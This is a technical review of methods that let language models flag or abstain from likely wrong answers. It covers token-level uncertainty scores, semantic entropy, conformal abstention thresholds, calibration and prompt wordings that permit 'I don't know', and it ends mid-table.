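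*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that splits generated text into short factual claims, matches each claim to its tokens and computes an uncertainty score for it. The program then highlights the claims that score above a threshold.

Their score, claim conditioned probability, removes two kinds of uncertainty that have nothing to do with whether the claim is true. One is about wording, such as "art" or "painting". The other is about what to mention next, such as a person's field of study or year of graduation. For each word, the program takes the most probable alternatives and substitutes them into the text one at a time. A language model trained to judge implication then labels each new version as implying the original, contradicting it or neither. The score is

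$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of words that keep the meaning}}{\text{probability of words that keep or contradict it}}$$

The original word counts as one that keeps the meaning. Words labelled "neither" are excluded because they would have started a different kind of claim.

Suppose the text so far is "She studied" and the model writes "painting" with a probability of 0.35. The alternatives are "art" at 0.15, "sculpture" at 0.10, "at" at 0.25 and "in" at 0.15. The score leaves out "at" and "in" because they would have led to a place or a date. If the program treats "art" as equivalent to "painting" and "sculpture" as a contradiction, the score is (0.35 + 0.15)/(0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10), or 0.83. Relying on the raw probability of 0.35 would have caused a false alarm. If "sculpture" had a probability of 0.35 and "at" had none, the raw probability of "painting" would be the same, but the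 score would fall to 0.59.

A claim's score is the product of its words' scores, with function words such as "the" fixed at 1. The method needs the original model's token distributions and many calls to the smaller model, but it doesn't run the original model again to check its answer. It was not yet efficient enough for large-scale use, according to Artem Shelmanov, one of the researchers, in *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations* (2024), an article from MBZUAI, the university where several of them work.

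Farquhar and colleagues handle long answers without log-probabilities. They turn each claim into questions it would answer, sample three new answers to each question, and compute the discrete semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The method needs several extra generations for every claim.

Once the claims have scores, the program can delete the doubtful ones instead of highlighting them. That doesn't help if the answer consists of a single claim, so Jiang and colleagues make the answer less specific. For example, a model that wrongly names Los Angeles as the largest city in the US can instead answer "a coastal city", which is also true of New York, the correct answer. The method samples answers, combines similar ones into progressively larger sets and has a language model write a statement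 that covers each set. The resulting answer is more likely to be true but less informative, and for some questions it may be no more useful than "uncertain".

### Deriving the threshold from the cost of a mistake

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns *a* and a wrong answer loses *L*. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - L(1-p) = p(1+L) - L$$

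Answering is better than abstaining when this exceeds *a*, which means

$$p > \frac{a+L}{1+L}$$

If abstaining scores zero, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*), the formula that Kalai and colleagues use. Penalties of *L* = 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90.

The value of *a* depends on what happens after the model abstains. Suppose the penalty is 3. If the system passes the question to a person who usually answers it, *a* might be 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.80. If "uncertain" only annoys the user, *a* might be −0.2, which lowers the threshold to 0.70.

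Replacing low-probability answers with a fallback is a version of Chow's rule. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri et al., 2024) credits Chow (1970) with proposing that a classifier should decline to predict when it is uncertain.

The rule needs a calibrated score, because *p* is the chance that the answer is right. The three-token answer from before scored 0.51, 0.60, 0.80 or 0.90, depending on the formula, and at most one of these can be the chance that it is right. The answer passes on all four scores when the penalty is 1, but when the penalty is 3, whether it passes depends on an arbitrary choice of formula.

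Logistic calibration addresses this by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts scores to probabilities, using questions whose answers the developer has graded. If answers with a geometric mean of 0.88 are right 75% of the time, the threshold for a penalty of 3 is 0.88 on the raw scale. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates three tasks: finding a more informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold. This distinction is useful because calibrating a score with a rising curve keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve how well the score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

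### Setting the threshold from labelled data

A developer who has a target error rate instead of a penalty can set the threshold directly from graded questions. If the developer simply picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on those questions, the error rate will sometimes exceed the target on new ones, because the threshold may have met it by chance.

Conformal abstention, the method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, adds a small correction. With *n* labelled questions and a target *α*, it picks the lowest threshold for which

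$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 questions and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through at most four wrong answers. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold can satisfy the formula at that target, so the system has to abstain every time.

In return, the expected share of questions that get a wrong answer is at most *α*. The guarantee holds for any score, calibrated or not. It assumes that the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, or more precisely that the order of all the questions carries no information. The bound applies to an average over possible sets of labelled questions, so a particular threshold can do somewhat worse. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give stricter versions that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

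The quality of the score determines how often the system has to abstain. The researchers tested Gemini Pro, a Google model, on two sets of questions. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the summed log-probability did about as well as counting how many samples agreed. On Temporal Sequences, a set of scheduling puzzles that often get long answers, the summed log-probability did considerably worse. The uncorrected method sometimes exceeded the target when there were few labelled questions.

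The guarantee covers only the answers that the grader marks as wrong, and graders make mistakes. On 100 of the scheduling puzzles, a common word-overlap measure misgraded 45 answers, while a prompted language model with a tuned cut-off misgraded four.

A more serious limitation is that *α* is the target share of wrong answers among all questions, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose a model is wrong half the time and its score is random. With a target of 5%, the system will abstain on about 90% of questions. Only 5% of all questions then get a wrong answer, which meets the target, but half of the answers given are still wrong.

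*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore seeks a guarantee about the answers given. The developer chooses the coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers, and the method computes a lower limit on the share of those answers that are right. Apart from a small correction, the limit is the share of right answers kept, times the model's accuracy before abstaining, divided by the coverage. If a model would get half of all questions right, but answers only half of them and keeps 80% of its right answers, the result is 0.80 × 0.50/0.50, or 80%. The formula uses the accuracy measured on a set of labelled questions in place of the true accuracy, so the limit is less reliable when that set is small.

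Choosing a threshold to meet a target error rate is harder when the rate is measured among the answers given rather than among all questions. Lowering the threshold lets more answers through without removing any, so the share of all questions answered wrongly never falls. The error rate among the answers given can rise or fall, because the added answers may be wrong or right. Meeting a 10% target takes at least nine right answers for each wrong one. As the threshold falls, the error rate on the labelled data can cross the target several times.

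*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which an earlier method's true error rate exceeds the target. That method picks the loosest threshold at which the data meet the target, with a small allowance. The paper's own method starts from a stricter threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, then loosens it to admit a limited number of extra answers. Suppose the safe threshold answers 40% of questions with a 5% error rate, the target is 10% and there are 1,000 calibration questions. The less conservative of the paper's two formulas then lets the threshold admit at most 20 more of those questions, or 2%. The limit is low because a safe threshold that answers few questions has little margin, however accurate its answers are.

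A simpler check is to fix the threshold in advance and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate. If the threshold lets through 59 answers to fresh questions and all of them are right, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among answers it lets through is below 5%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, a method that uses such bounds to choose the threshold itself.

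None of these guarantees holds when the kind of question changes. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data and explicitly disclaims conformal validity for that reason. A threshold set on trivia may be wrong for customers' questions about their bills, so the labelled questions should come from the system's real traffic.

### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

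A developer who runs an open-weight model can read its whole probability distribution, which is partly why Tomani and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 models. Commercial interfaces reveal less, and least of all for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered log-probabilities since o1-preview, the company's first. Access partly returned when later models made reasoning optional. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to "none".

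Even then, the results vary. The same user got an empty list after turning on structured outputs, which force the reply into a fixed format and would have made the answer tokens easy to locate. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 returned the top 20 tokens at each position but that the same request to GPT-5.4-mini failed.

Google's Gemini has a mode that accepts requests written for OpenAI's interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that this mode rejected a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that the mode did not support them yet, but did not rule out access through Gemini's own interface.

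These are mostly users' reports, and they don't cover GPT-6, Claude or Gemini 4. A developer should send a test request to the exact model, with the exact settings, before designing a system around log-probabilities. Turning off reasoning to get log-probabilities may also lose more right answers than the fallback saves.

When log-probabilities are unavailable, agreement between samples can be used instead. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) samples several chains of reasoning, uses the vote for the leading answer as the confidence score, and sets the threshold with the same conformal method as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues.

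### Combining an instruction with a gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared a prompt that tells the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient with a gate, a program that blocks the output. The gate does not use log-probabilities. It averages three numbers between 0 and 1 and blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45:

- the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority
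- the overlap in wording between the answers to the original question and a rephrased version
- the share of the answer's content words that appear in the documents supplied with the question.

The main test had 50 hand-written questions, ten in each of five categories. Ten were answerable from the supplied documents. For the other 40, the model should have abstained because the answer was missing, the documents contradicted each other, or the prompt demanded a confident reply without evidence. The hallucination rate is the share of all 50 questions that the model answered when it should have abstained. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it also includes one wrong answer to an answerable question.

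| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that neither mechanism was enough alone, but the results support this only weakly. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it reduced the rate from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question. The instruction also reportedly made the two newer models wrongly abstain on 10% of answerable questions, which is one question per model. A program that always abstained would have been right on 80% of the 50 questions, the same as the gate with GPT-4o-mini.

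The gate's most informative failure was on questions where two documents disagreed. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, it let through answers to seven of the ten such questions. The models consistently gave one document's answer, so their samples agreed and the words appeared in the documents. Token probabilities might well fail to reveal this error too, since a model that consistently follows one document may also give its answer a high probability.

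In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, without any documents, and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. The instruction made GPT-3.5-turbo abstain on 62 questions, and the gate blocked 98 to 100 for each model. But without documents, the third number is always 0, so the other two must total at least 1.35 out of 2 for an answer to pass. The gate may have blocked many correct answers, but the test didn't measure how many.

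The combined system makes about 22 model calls per question. A log-probability fallback needs only the call that produced the answer.

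## How well low token probabilities predict wrong answers

A log-probability fallback takes almost no extra computation, but it can only remove wrong answers that the model gave a low probability. The share of errors that fit this description varies with the model, the questions and the score used, so developers have to measure it on questions with known answers.

### Testing a score on labelled questions

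The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts graded answers into bins by score, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of its answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\right|$$

Here are 100 answers from an imaginary model that only ever gives three scores.

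| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 43 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The model is overconfident in all three bins, by 0.13, 0.20 and 0.05. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.135.

Temperature scaling can correct this kind of overconfidence. It converts each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides by a temperature *T* and converts the result back. The developer picks the *T* that best fits the graded answers. A temperature of 2.5 gives the scores in the last column and lowers the ECE to about 0.005.

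Scaling doesn't change the AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Pairing each of the 75 right answers with each of the 25 wrong ones gives 1,875 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 963 pairs, and the scores are equal in 589. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.67. With only 25 wrong answers, the margin of error is about 0.11 either way.

The one exception is that if the developer applies the temperature to the logits of a question with more than two choices, the ranking of questions by top probability can change. Suppose the top two choices on one question each have a probability of 0.50, while another question has a top choice at 0.48 and three others at about 0.17 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the first question's top probability is still 0.50, but the second's rises to 0.72. The AUROC can then change slightly, even though the top choice on each question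 stays the same.

### Why next-word training tends to produce calibration

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to real text. In its 2025 paper on hallucination, OpenAI briefly argues that this should also calibrate the model.

Take every text to which the model gives a probability above some cut-off, and call this set *A*. Let *p̂*(*A*) be the total probability that the model gives to the set, and *p*(*A*) the share of real text that belongs to it. The paper's measure of miscalibration is the gap between the two:

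$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

Now multiply the probability of every text in *A* by a factor *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still sum to 1. The loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)\big)$$

At *s* = 1, the slope of this curve is *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), so its size is δ. If δ isn't zero, raising or lowering *s* slightly will reduce the loss. So if a model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and its training has reached a minimum, its δ should be close to zero.

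Suppose a model puts 80% of its probability on texts in *A*, but only 60% of real text is in *A*. The slope is 0.20, so a smaller *s* reduces the loss. The loss is lowest at *s* = 0.375, which lowers the model's total probability for *A* to 60% and cuts the loss by about 0.10.

The argument covers only a single cut-off, whereas ECE covers the whole range of scores. The argument also applies only to text like the training data, not to whatever users ask. Calibration doesn't require knowledge either, since a model that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero.

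### Calibrated models and one-off facts

The same paper proves that a calibrated raw model will still make errors. The theorem concerns facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. Each question has one right answer, picked at random, and the training data contain only right answers and "I don't know" responses. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by the number of training examples *N*. If every question has at least *W* possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%,

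$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

The error rate is the share of all responses, including abstentions, that are wrong. With 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least 18.0%. OpenAI also shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so the lower bound is nearly tight.

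One-off facts matter because their share of the training examples is a good estimate of how often the model will need a fact it has never seen. Alan Turing devised this estimate, which applies to random samples in general. If one-off birthdays make up 20% of the training examples, the model will need a birthday it has never seen about 20% of the time.

"I don't know" responses in the training data don't solve the problem, because how often they appear depends on what the writers knew, which has little to do with what the model knows. Suppose the data give a date for 70% of obscure people and "I don't know" for the other 30%. A calibrated model asked about someone it has never seen will name a date 70% of the time, and the date will nearly always be wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" about such people would avoid these errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated, because it would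 give dates no probability when they make up 70% of the answers in the data.

A model can therefore avoid these errors only by giving up calibration in this sense. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate.

In this example, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of only about 0.002. That low probability is a warning, but it doesn't stop the model from writing a date.

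### Before and after post-training

Post-training optimises for something other than predicting existing text, so the argument about the loss no longer applies. Two early results suggested that post-training worsens calibration. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues' large raw models were well calibrated, but their post-trained model needed a temperature of 2.5 to be well calibrated. The GPT-4 technical report of 2023 shows good calibration on four-option multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards, in histograms that OpenAI reprinted in the 2025 paper.

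A model's calibration can get worse without its scores becoming worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tomani and colleagues compared raw Llama 2 models with versions trained on human feedback, a common form of post-training. The trained 70-billion-parameter model was more confident, and its sampled answers had fewer distinct meanings. But its scores still ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before, and sometimes better. The table gives the AUROC for two scores, the summed log-probability of one answer and the semantic entropy of several.

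| Questions | Log-probability, raw | Log-probability, post-trained | Semantic entropy, raw | Semantic entropy, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SciQA (scholarly knowledge) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

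The log-probability became a better predictor of wrong answers on all five sets, and its average rose from 0.55 to 0.67. One plausible reason is that post-trained models phrase their answers more uniformly, so less of the probability depends on wording. Semantic entropy already accounts for differences in wording, and its average barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.69. On the mathematics problems, neither score was much better than chance.

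Llama 2 is now several generations old, and most newer measurements also use small open models. Outsiders can rarely repeat them on the leading reasoning models, whose interfaces often withhold log-probabilities. Even with log-probabilities, they would learn little from the probability of the final answer once the model had written out its reasoning.

### Right answers with low probabilities

A fallback withholds right answers when the model gives them low probabilities. The most common cause is that an answer can be worded in several ways, which splits the probability among them. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect on Natural Questions, a set of real Google Search queries. For Llama-3.1-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.197 when the score was the probability of the exact text, and 0.028 when it was based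 on semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. For Mistral-7B, the ECE fell from 0.328 to 0.023.

The review also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower Brier scores are better. Grouping answers by meaning lowered it from 0.417 to 0.199 for Llama and from 0.442 to 0.256 for Mistral. Giving every answer a score of 0.50 would produce a Brier score of 0.25, so Mistral's new scores, though well calibrated, were slightly worse by this measure than a constant.

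Other questions have several right answers with different meanings, so grouping by meaning can't merge them. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered "Saudi Arabia" five times, and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. The paper lists Qatar among the hallucinations, although the US has designated Qatar and Kuwait as major non-NATO allies. "Qatar" had a probability of 2%, so an "I don't know" fallback would have blocked it.

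A more ambitious approach is to detect whether a low probability comes from ignorance or from the many ways a text can continue. Ahdritz and colleagues did this by comparing a small model with a larger one. When the small model was unsure of the next token but the large one was nearly certain, they concluded that the token was knowable and that the small model lacked the knowledge. They then trained simple classifiers to identify these cases from the small model's internal activations. The classifiers were almost perfect on Wikipedia text and also worked well on computer code and foreign-language text without further training. The researchers took care that the classifiers couldn't succeed just by measuring the small model's uncertainty.

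Their second method needs neither training labels nor a larger model. It places a completed sentence before the same unfinished sentence and checks whether the model copies the answer. In the paper's example, the model might at first give Sweden and Norway 40% each as the country where the lake Vänern lies. After reading "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", it might give Norway 90%, because it treats the question as having one answer. After reading that Sweden has beautiful landscapes, it should be less likely to repeat "landscapes", because "cities" would still be a sensible continuation. A large shift towards the hint therefore suggests that the original uncertainty came from a lack of knowledge.

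On Llama models, this method separated the two kinds of uncertainty with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for ordinary entropy. It failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat the hint regardless of the question. Ahdritz and colleagues did not consider either method ready for practical use, because their classifiers still missed too many of the cases they were meant to find in realistic text.

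### Wrong answers with high probabilities

A fallback lets through every wrong answer that scores above the threshold. Some of these errors come from the training data. The theorem about one-off facts assumes error-free data, but OpenAI notes that real collections of text contain many false statements, which models can reproduce. A popular misconception can therefore get a high probability. Post-training removes some of these errors, including certain conspiracy theories.

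Learned misconceptions behave differently from invented birthdays. Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop semantic entropy, argues in Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* (2024) that "hallucination" has become a useless term because it covers so many kinds of error. Semantic entropy targets confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so they tend to change when someone asks again. A learned misconception usually comes back the same each time, so repeated sampling misses it. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that sampling measures only a model's confidence in its own answers.

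High-probability errors can occur even without misconceptions or bad calibration. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 5% of the answers it scores at 0.95. As models improve, high-probability errors make up a larger share of all errors. The table compares two perfectly calibrated models on 1,000 questions. Both score every answer at either 0.95 or 0.50, and scores below 0.75 trigger the fallback.

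| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored 0.95 | 800 | 980 |
| Answers scored 0.50 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong answers above the threshold | 40 | 49 |
| Wrong answers below the threshold | 100 | 10 |
| Share of wrong answers the fallback removes | 71% | 17% |

If a share *h* of a model's wrong answers score above the threshold, the fallback can remove at most 1 − *h* of them. In this example, a threshold high enough to catch the remaining errors would block every answer. To do better, the system needs a score that separates the wrong answers at 0.95 from the right ones, or another source of information such as a search engine.

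Combining token probabilities with agreement between samples can give a better score. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that each signal works in some cases where the other fails, and proposes three ways to combine them. The first pools token uncertainty across all the sampled answers, the second chooses how to score a question based on how many different meanings the samples have, and the third trains a classifier on both kinds of evidence. The paper acknowledges that errors the model makes consistently and with high confidence remain difficult to identify.

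### How many errors a threshold removes

An AUROC can be hard to convert into the number of errors prevented. The conversion is straightforward if the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. In the table, the model is right 75% of the time before abstaining, and the threshold keeps 90% of its right answers.

| AUROC | Share of wrong answers withheld | Error rate among answers |
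|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 18% | 23% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 21% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 5% |

At an AUROC of 0.70, which is close to the post-trained Llama 2 averages, the fallback would withhold less than a third of the wrong answers and lower the error rate by only four percentage points. Real scores don't follow smooth curves, and many confident errors would make the results at high thresholds worse than those in the table.

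Tomani and colleagues tested this kind of abstention on TriviaQA, where the post-trained Llama 2 model was right 84.4% of the time. When they withheld the 5% of answers with the highest semantic entropy, accuracy on the rest rose to 86.0%. Withholding 25% raised it to 92.6%.

| Withheld | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
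| none | 84.4 | 15.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 81.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 69.4 | 5.6 | 15.0 | 10.0 |

Withholding the least certain quarter of the answers removed about 64% of the errors and kept 82% of the right answers. This gives a *J* of just under 0.5, much better than random abstention. But most of the withheld answers were right, and more than a third of the errors were among the three quarters of answers scored as most certain. These results also required several samples per question. The log-probability of a single answer had a lower AUROC on the same questions (0.80 instead of 0.85), so a fallback based on it would probably have done somewhat worse.

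Thresholding log-probability failed on unanswerable questions, such as what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. When Tomani and colleagues mixed these with similar answerable questions, the post-trained model's log-probability distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Counting words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in the response worked better, with an AUROC of 0.75. A filter based on this count caught nearly half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly blocked 10% of the answerable ones. On the ordinary question sets, where the task was to detect wrong answers, the same count had an average AUROC of only 0.53. A developer who expects both unanswerable and ordinary questions may therefore need two checks.

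Newer tests on small models have produced similar AUROCs. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that doesn't use token probabilities on four models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The method estimates how many different meanings a model's answers could have, including meanings that haven't appeared in the samples. With five samples per question, it had an average AUROC of 0.69 across four question sets, compared with 0.64 for discrete semantic entropy. With ten samples, a simpler score had the highest AUROC, 0.70, although it was worse at estimating the number of meanings, so counting meanings more accurately did not reliably make errors easier to detect.

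### The University of Miami method

In October 2026, news outlets reported that researchers at the University of Miami had found a way to help language models recognise unreliable answers. The method checks whether a model's probabilities stay stable under small changes, according to Finance.ua's *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»*, a Russian-language summary of a Tech Xplore article. The summary doesn't name the paper, which is probably the one by Vipulanandan and colleagues at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The university, the model families and the number of experiments (116) all match.

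The method starts like semantic entropy, by sampling about ten answers and recording their probabilities. It then estimates how unstable each probability is, using mathematics from quantum physics but running on an ordinary computer. The program fits a smooth curve to the sampled probabilities and treats the curve as the wave function of a small quantum system. It calculates how much a slight disturbance would change the system, and takes a large change as a sign that the probability is unreliable. Only testing can show whether this reflects real instability in the language model, because the program disturbs the fitted system and never reruns the model with a different prompt or altered weights.

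The next step moves unstable probabilities towards 0.5. If *p* is the original probability and *U* its estimated instability, the program replaces *p* with the value of *q* that maximises

$$-\log\big(q^2 + (1-q)^2\big) - \frac{\lambda}{U}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is largest when *q* is 0.5. The second is a penalty that grows as *q* moves away from *p*, and the constant λ sets its strength. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If *p* is 0.90 and fairly stable, so that λ/*U* is 10, the adjusted probability is about 0.88. If λ/*U* is 1, it is about 0.70. The program then groups the answers by meaning and computes a variant of semantic entropy from the adjusted probabilities.

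The paper's worked example, a question about oil producers, shows a weakness in the calculation. "Saudi Arabia" had a probability of 0.58, but its share after grouping was 0.89 because the calculation added the same probability once for each of the five times the answer appeared. The paper says the adjustment then raised this share, but its table shows a fall to 0.86.

Vipulanandan and colleagues ran their 116 experiments on eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions and one of mathematical word problems. They also compressed the models to lower numerical precision, as developers often do to save memory, and found that this reduced AUROC only slightly. They summarise their comparisons mainly as win rates, the share of experiments in which one method beat another. The new method had the best win rates, but these don't show how large the differences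 were. In the captions to the detailed results, they describe its AUROC as comparable to or higher than that of existing methods.

One of the weaker methods showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as the score. This avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways, but methods that group answers by meaning consistently did better in these tests.

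Finance.ua also mentions a step that estimates the probability of answers the model could have given but didn't. The main method in the ICLR paper has no such step, so the article may partly describe later work. Pan and colleagues make this kind of estimate with a refined version of Turing's rule. For the oil question, where five answers appeared only once in ten samples, their formula puts about 29% of the probability on meanings that hadn't appeared. This can be calculated more directly from the token probabilities. The six different answers had a combined probability of 0.94, which leaves at most 6% for everything else.

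The method can't be used with interfaces that hide token probabilities, and the researchers caution that larger models may behave differently. The adjustment changed the entropy most when the original entropy was between about 0.25 and 0.75, and hardly at all when it was near zero. A single fixed threshold in that middle range could be unreliable, so the researchers recommend checking answers in the range against other evidence before deciding whether to show them.

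## Telling the model in the prompt that it may say "I don't know"

A developer can tell the model in the prompt when to abstain, rather than filter its answers with a program. This needs no log-probabilities, so it works with any chat model, and it usually takes one call per question. But the developer can set the threshold only through the wording, and most wordings don't specify one.

### Six wordings

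| Wording | Example | What the model has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Bare permission | "If you don't know, say so." | how sure it has to be to count as knowing |
| Listed choice | "(E) I don't know" | when to choose it, and whether it counts as a mistake |
| Worked examples | sample questions, some with the reply "I don't know" | the threshold behind the examples |
| Warning | "Mistakes here can do serious harm." | how much worse a mistake is than no answer |
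| Stated penalty | "A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and 'I don't know' earns 0." | its own chance of being right |
| Stated penalty and confidence | the same, plus "State the probability that your answer is right." | its own chance of being right, which it now has to write down |

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Under the first four wordings, it could either answer or abstain without disobeying the prompt. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, it should abstain, because the threshold is then 75%. The model still has to work out that threshold, so it's safer to state it in the prompt as well. Asking for a confidence gives the developer a number to compare with the results, but it doesn't make the rule any clearer.

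Researchers often leave the threshold unspecified too. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, describes an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. The paper doesn't state how confident the model should be to attempt an answer.

Permission to say "I don't know" can fail completely on its own. In one of OpenAI's birthday tests, the prompt asked for a date only "if you know", but an open-source model still gave three different wrong dates. The prompt specified a format for the date but none for abstaining, which may have made a date more likely. Listing "I don't know" as an answer choice avoids that problem and is easy to grade.

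### The "abstain clause" study

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of warnings and worked examples. It used 2,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the trivia set PopQA, and a new set about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of South India. Every question had five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above". The researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one in half of the questions.

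They asked each question with the listed option alone, then again with an "abstain clause" added. The clause warned that mistakes could have extreme negative effects and told the model to choose the option if it had the slightest suspicion that it might not know the answer. A stronger version added that the developer would go to prison for the model's mistakes. The table shows MMLU results for the largest and smallest of the six models, including a run with five worked examples and no warning.

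| Model | Prompt | Right, when the answer was listed | Chose the option, when the answer was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | option only | 77% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | five examples | 80% | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | warning | 75% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | stronger warning | 76% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | option only | 47% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | five examples | 46% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | warning | 27% | 71% |
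| Mistral 7B | stronger warning | 45% | 30% |

The milder warning barely reduced GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers, but it reduced Mistral 7B's by more than two fifths. The stronger warning had much less effect on Mistral, so a developer can't assume that more forceful language will produce more abstention.

The merged option makes the last column hard to interpret, because a model that knows the answer can choose "none of the above" with full confidence. When Madhusudhan and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step, with no warning in the prompt, it chose the option on 39% of the questions whose correct answer was missing, up from 26%. It may have become more cautious, or it may have worked out the answer and noticed that it wasn't listed.

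### Plain permission on PopQA

Zong and colleagues tested prompts on open questions, where this ambiguity doesn't arise. They used all 14,267 questions in PopQA, many of which concern obscure people and works. The models were GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. (The paper's appendix gives GPT-5 mini's identifier as "openai/gpt-5.5", which doesn't match, although the low scores suggest the smaller model.)

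One prompt contained only a request for an answer. Another included permission to abstain ("If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'") and a request for a best guess after any abstention, in the same response.

| Model | Permission | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Capture | Retention | *J* |
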